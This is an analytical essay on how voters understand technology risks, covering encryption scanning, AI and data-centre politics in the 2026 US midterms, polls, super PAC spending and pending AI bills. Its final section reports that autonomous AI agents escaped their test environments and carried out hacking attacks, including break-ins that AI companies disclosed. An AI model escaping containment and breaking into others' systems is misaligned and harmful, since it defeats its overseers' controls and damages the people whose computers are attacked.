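None of this settles the question, because the measures of knowledge are crude and the quizzes barely cover the facts that would matter most to a decision about scanning. Someone may have followed the Apple case closely on television without hearing how the software could affect other phones. Someone who can choose a strong password may not know why most alarms from a 99.9% accurate program would be false.

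Better information could also raise or lower support for security measures. Three quarters of the people in the 2018 survey by Abu-Salma and colleagues thought outsiders could already read their encrypted messages. If they learned that this was generally untrue, a backdoor would seem like a larger loss. But people who imagine an employee reading every message might be reassured to learn how fingerprint matching works. The net effect would depend on which mistakes were more common, and nobody has measured that well.

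Voters who fully understood a program could still disagree about it. One might know that it produces a million false flags for every 900 real finds and still want it, as long as a reviewer quickly dismissed the false ones and nobody called the police. Another, like the European Parliament's negotiators, could object to searching people who aren't suspected of anything, even if the program never made a mistake.

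A fairer test would resemble the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing material that both sides have checked, let them question experts from each side, and then repeat the survey. The result would show what people might think after a weekend spent studying the issue. It would be less useful for predicting an election, because most voters will not have studied the issue that closely.

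### Relying on someone who knows

Voters don't need to understand encryption if they can find someone trustworthy who does. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested this on a set of complicated car insurance proposals that Californians voted on in 1988. In a 1994 study, he found that voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew which one the insurance industry backed, voted much like voters who knew the details, because they had worked out from the industry's position what the proposals would do.

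Larry Bartels, another political scientist, found limits to such shortcuts. In 1996 he used American election surveys from 1972 to 1992 to estimate how people would have voted if they had been as well informed as the best-informed voters of similar backgrounds. He estimated that sitting presidents did about five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Well-informed people may differ from others in ways the surveys missed, but the result suggests that uninformed voters' mistakes don't fully cancel out.

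The shortcut worked in California because the insurers' interest was obvious. On scanning, voters hear opposite advice from groups that all have some claim to trust. Police and children's charities know far more than most people about abuse, and computer scientists know far more about what scanning would do to a phone. A sensible voter could believe the police about the scale of the crimes and the scientists about the risks of the software. That is difficult because each group also offers a conclusion about the whole policy, which depends on matters outside its expertise.

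Party affiliation made little difference to Americans' views in 2016, when 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats told Pew that Apple should unlock the phone. The gap was wider when Pew later asked about encryption in general, with 53% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats in favour of government access. The Nordic respondents disagreed about which institution they would trust to oversee a backdoor.

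Lueks and colleagues warn that surveys on acceptance of technology don't distinguish justified trust from misplaced trust. For example, FRA found that only 11% of Swedes worry about law enforcement reading their private messages without permission, compared with 58% of Poles. Both may be judging their own police fairly, since Polish authorities had used spyware against opposition politicians under a previous government. But trusting the police gives Swedes no reason to think a criminal couldn't use the same access, and 45% of them already worry about criminals reading their messages.

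## AI risk as an election issue in the United States

Candidates in the November 2026 midterms could have warned voters about at least six dangers from AI: harm to children from chatbots, lost jobs, higher electricity bills, falling behind China, cyberattacks, and humans losing control of the technology. They spent the most money warning about electricity bills, probably the least frightening of the six.

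### Why campaigns chose electricity bills

AI runs in data centres, which use a great deal of power. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on adverts about data centres during the general election, according to AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats spent $140 million of this and Republicans spent $28 million. Almost all the adverts were negative, and AdImpact could not identify one that made an openly positive case. More than half the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

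NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats each spent a little over $20 million on data-centre adverts between January and August, and made largely the same argument about tax breaks and rising bills. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where Republicans were competing for their party's nomination for governor. Six of the nine data-centre adverts in that race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the runoff.

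Campaigns used the other threats less. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a Montana advert in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Republicans mostly raised China and jobs as reasons to build data centres, although fear of losing work to AI also added to local opposition to the centres. Cyberattacks hardly appear in accounts of the advertising.

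Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns advertised on "tech accountability", most often by linking technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. The group campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to do the same. Its listed search terms include "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", but none for job losses, China, cyberattacks or loss of control. The count therefore shows that the subject was widespread, but it can't be used to rank the threats.

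There were fewer adverts about human extinction than research on dread would predict. A voter has no way to check a warning of extinction, whereas an electricity bill arrives every month. Cheap electricity is also a valence issue, and a candidate can blame a high bill on a particular company or an opponent's vote for a tax break. Democrats also had a recent success to copy. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity.

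Voters were already worried about data centres before most of the advertising about them appeared. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NPR, 77% of Americans were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs. Adverts mentioned data centres a handful of times in January, 62 times in June and about 164 times in August. Candidates may have made an existing worry more salient.

The worry that data centres would raise electricity bills was partly justified. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market that covers Ohio, Pennsylvania and all or part of 11 other states, calculated in 2025 that data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because more customers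 shared the fixed costs of the grid. Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on how much spare capacity the region has and who pays for new equipment.

The federal government plays little part in permitting data centres, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR, so it is unclear what a senator could do about them. Governors have more influence, and races for governor accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million spent on these adverts up to August.

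### What Republicans wrote in private

Two leaked Republican memos show how the party planned to respond to a threat its opponents had chosen. In August the committee that runs the party's Senate campaigns wrote to leading AI companies about Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, was calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the committee told the companies to explain who benefits from a data centre and who pays for it.

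A month later Tony Fabrizio, President Trump's pollster, advised Republican candidates in a memo to first "validate" voters' concerns about bills, the power grid and water (Isenstadt, 2026, in *Scoop*). They should then refuse to support any project that families would have to subsidise, and only after that argue for projects whose developers supply their own power. He advised them not to lead with jobs or China.

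Fabrizio found that voters opposed building more data centres without conditions by 65% to 24%, but 61% would allow them with conditions. As in the NSPCC's poll on encryption, the answers don't show what people would want if nobody could meet the conditions.

Whereas the planners of Britain's "No Place to Hide" campaign saw an uninformed public that they could lead, Fabrizio believed the public had already made up its mind and advised candidates to adopt its concerns as their own standard. Some politicians had already changed position. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025 but signed an order restricting data-centre development in August 2026. Husted, who had championed data centres as lieutenant governor, introduced a bill to protect customers from the costs. Trump did not follow his pollster's advice, and on the day Fabrizio sent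 the memo he called the backlash "all a hoax."

### Did AI decide votes?

Very few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote in an open-ended question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

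Most of the gap comes from the difference between the questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major, and people readily agree that something matters when a pollster brings it up. Asking for the most important issue probably also understates the effect, because someone who answers "the cost of living" may be thinking of an electricity bill. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a better sense of how much the issue affected votes. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one in their area and still mainly voted Republican.

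NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centres among battleground voters, in a poll that the advocacy group Climate Power publicised. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so this lead means little without a comparison to their lead on other issues.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The libertarian magazine suggests that Democrats could not stand out by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. A simpler possible explanation is that Democrats used the message in close races. According to Tech Oversight, it appeared in 86% of Senate races rated as toss-ups, and candidates in those races usually win by less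 than candidates in safe ones, regardless of their adverts.

Super PACs devoted to AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to figures Gage cites from a campaign finance tracker. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
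| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a political liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, which suggests that voters were rejecting Republicans rather than rewarding support for AI safety.

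Gage gives the same warning about the ten defeated candidates, since most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. One of the ten, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat from Los Angeles, so a swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but a single race is weak evidence.

AI clearly decided some local ballots. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, by Gage's count. These votes are better evidence than the candidate races because people could oppose a data centre without changing party. But they took place where there was enough opposition to force a vote, so they don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way.

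Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's view fits the polls better, but politicians may still act on the other one. Husted lost, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The Republican committee had predicted that politicians would avoid data centres if the projects were blamed for a defeat, and politicians can react this way even if the blame is undeserved.

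### What voters fear, and whether one fear displaces another

A year before the campaign, more Americans worried about AI's effects on politics and jobs than about its electricity use. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 77% worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about how much electricity it needs. The 77% who worried about electricity costs in June 2026 were answering a different question, about data centres and prices, so concern about electricity may have risen less than the change from 61% to 77% suggests.

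In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Americans said they had heard a lot about AI, but 53% lacked confidence that they could tell whether a person or a computer had made something. Neither question measures whether people understand the dangers of AI. Someone may know how a chatbot works but not know whether a data centre will raise their utility bill, or whether a company could stop an AI system that behaved in ways nobody intended.

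Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract the public from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

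The headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract voters from present harms, because the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance.

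Survey results are weaker evidence about politicians and newspapers. A survey participant can tick "very concerned" for every danger on a list, but a congressional committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for discrimination. Researchers would have to count hearings, bills and articles to test for that kind of distraction. The midterms don't support the claim that extinction distracts from present harms either, since candidates overwhelmingly talked about costs that voters already faced.

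### What the bills would do

Congress's main AI bills address different dangers from the ones the adverts stressed. Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

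| Proposal | Sponsor | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways; lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

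All three regulate AI models, so they would do very little about electricity bills. Voters angry about data centres helped elect a Congress that may pass laws about loss of control of AI. Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act early in 2027, partly because members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Trump would still have to sign it. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which specialists with a proposal ready wait for a change of government. The sponsors say openly what their bills are for, so it would be unfair to call this a trick.

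Congress could also act without a new law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in the coming year and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries. Before the vote, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would summon AI chief executives if they won the House.

Laws on chatbots and children match the public argument for them much more closely. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That autumn California passed a law on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It requires companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These requirements address the stated danger, and most adults would hardly notice them.

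The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would go further by banning AI companions for minors and making chatbot companies check their users' ages. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sponsored the EARN IT Act with Lindsey Graham, introduced it with the Republican Josh Hawley in October 2025. Child protection again brought the two parties together, and the age checks would again apply to adults too.

### Two accusations of bad faith

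In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which compared people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition. Those supporters included Baptists who sincerely thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers who profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that some AI executives resemble the bootleggers, because expensive rules would keep out smaller competitors.

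Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it warns about AI. It gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm and would be subject to the rules that the group's network promotes. It has also warned of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares to the public. In October 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that a record share sale would speed up the technology Anthropic calls dangerous. Anthropic's warnings could still be true even if it profits from them.

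The accusation that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals fits its record less well. The company endorsed a 2025 California law that largely spares them, since its main duties fall on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Complying would take Anthropic little extra work, though, because the law mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing such plans.

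The accusation also treats the laboratories and their critics as one group. Hashim and colleagues quote the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wants AI progress to stop now, "starting unilaterally with Anthropic and/or OpenAI stopping". No laboratory could have a commercial reason to want that. Advocates have other incentives to exaggerate, since alarm brings them donations and attention. Before the vote, safety groups published new claims almost daily that AI would matter in the election. Industry groups accused them, with some justification, of trying to take credit for victories that had other causes.

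The opposite accusation is that industry groups dismiss real dangers as panic to avoid regulation. They too have money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Leading the Future wants a federal law to override state laws. If Congress then passed weak rules or none, the companies would escape most regulation. The Republican committee's memo partly supports the accusation, because in it the committee asked the companies to fix voters' "perceptions" of data centres. But the committee also wanted them to explain who pays, which is a fair question.

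Some people who describe public concern as panic plainly believe that it is. Reason called the reaction to data centres a "moral panic", and a libertarian magazine would probably oppose restrictions on building them regardless of any financial interest. Under Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, a moral panic must be disproportionate to the threat, and the article offers no evidence that this one is. It says that voters mainly worry about electricity prices, and higher prices are a real cost in some regions. People with no investment to protect can also doubt that AI will escape human control.

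Money creates a motive on both sides, and neither motive shows how large the risks are.

### Urgency that came from events

Some of the year's most alarming AI news came from outside political campaigns. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes Toluse Olorunnipa of *The Atlantic* on how "swarms of autonomous AI agents" (AI systems that do tasks by themselves) escaped their test environments during the summer and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves disclosed break-ins by agents, according to a Reuters report in December. A company may gain from predicting that AI will become dangerous, because the prediction also makes its product sound powerful. An admission that its own agents broke into other people's computers is more credible, because the company gains much less from it and could face lawsuits and investigations.

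Clubic, a French technology site, reported that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Someone who wanted to alarm people could quote only that total. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has barely changed, and someone could use that figure to reassure people. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, and that number doubles if the total doubles while the share stays the same.

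Candidates could have cited these events as a threat with dates, victims and technical records, but they kept campaigning on electricity. Most voters had not lost anything they could trace to an AI agent, and neither party had an obvious opponent to blame for the break-ins. The bills correspond more closely to these events than the campaigns did. For example, the SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended harm to others would cover an agent that escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems.
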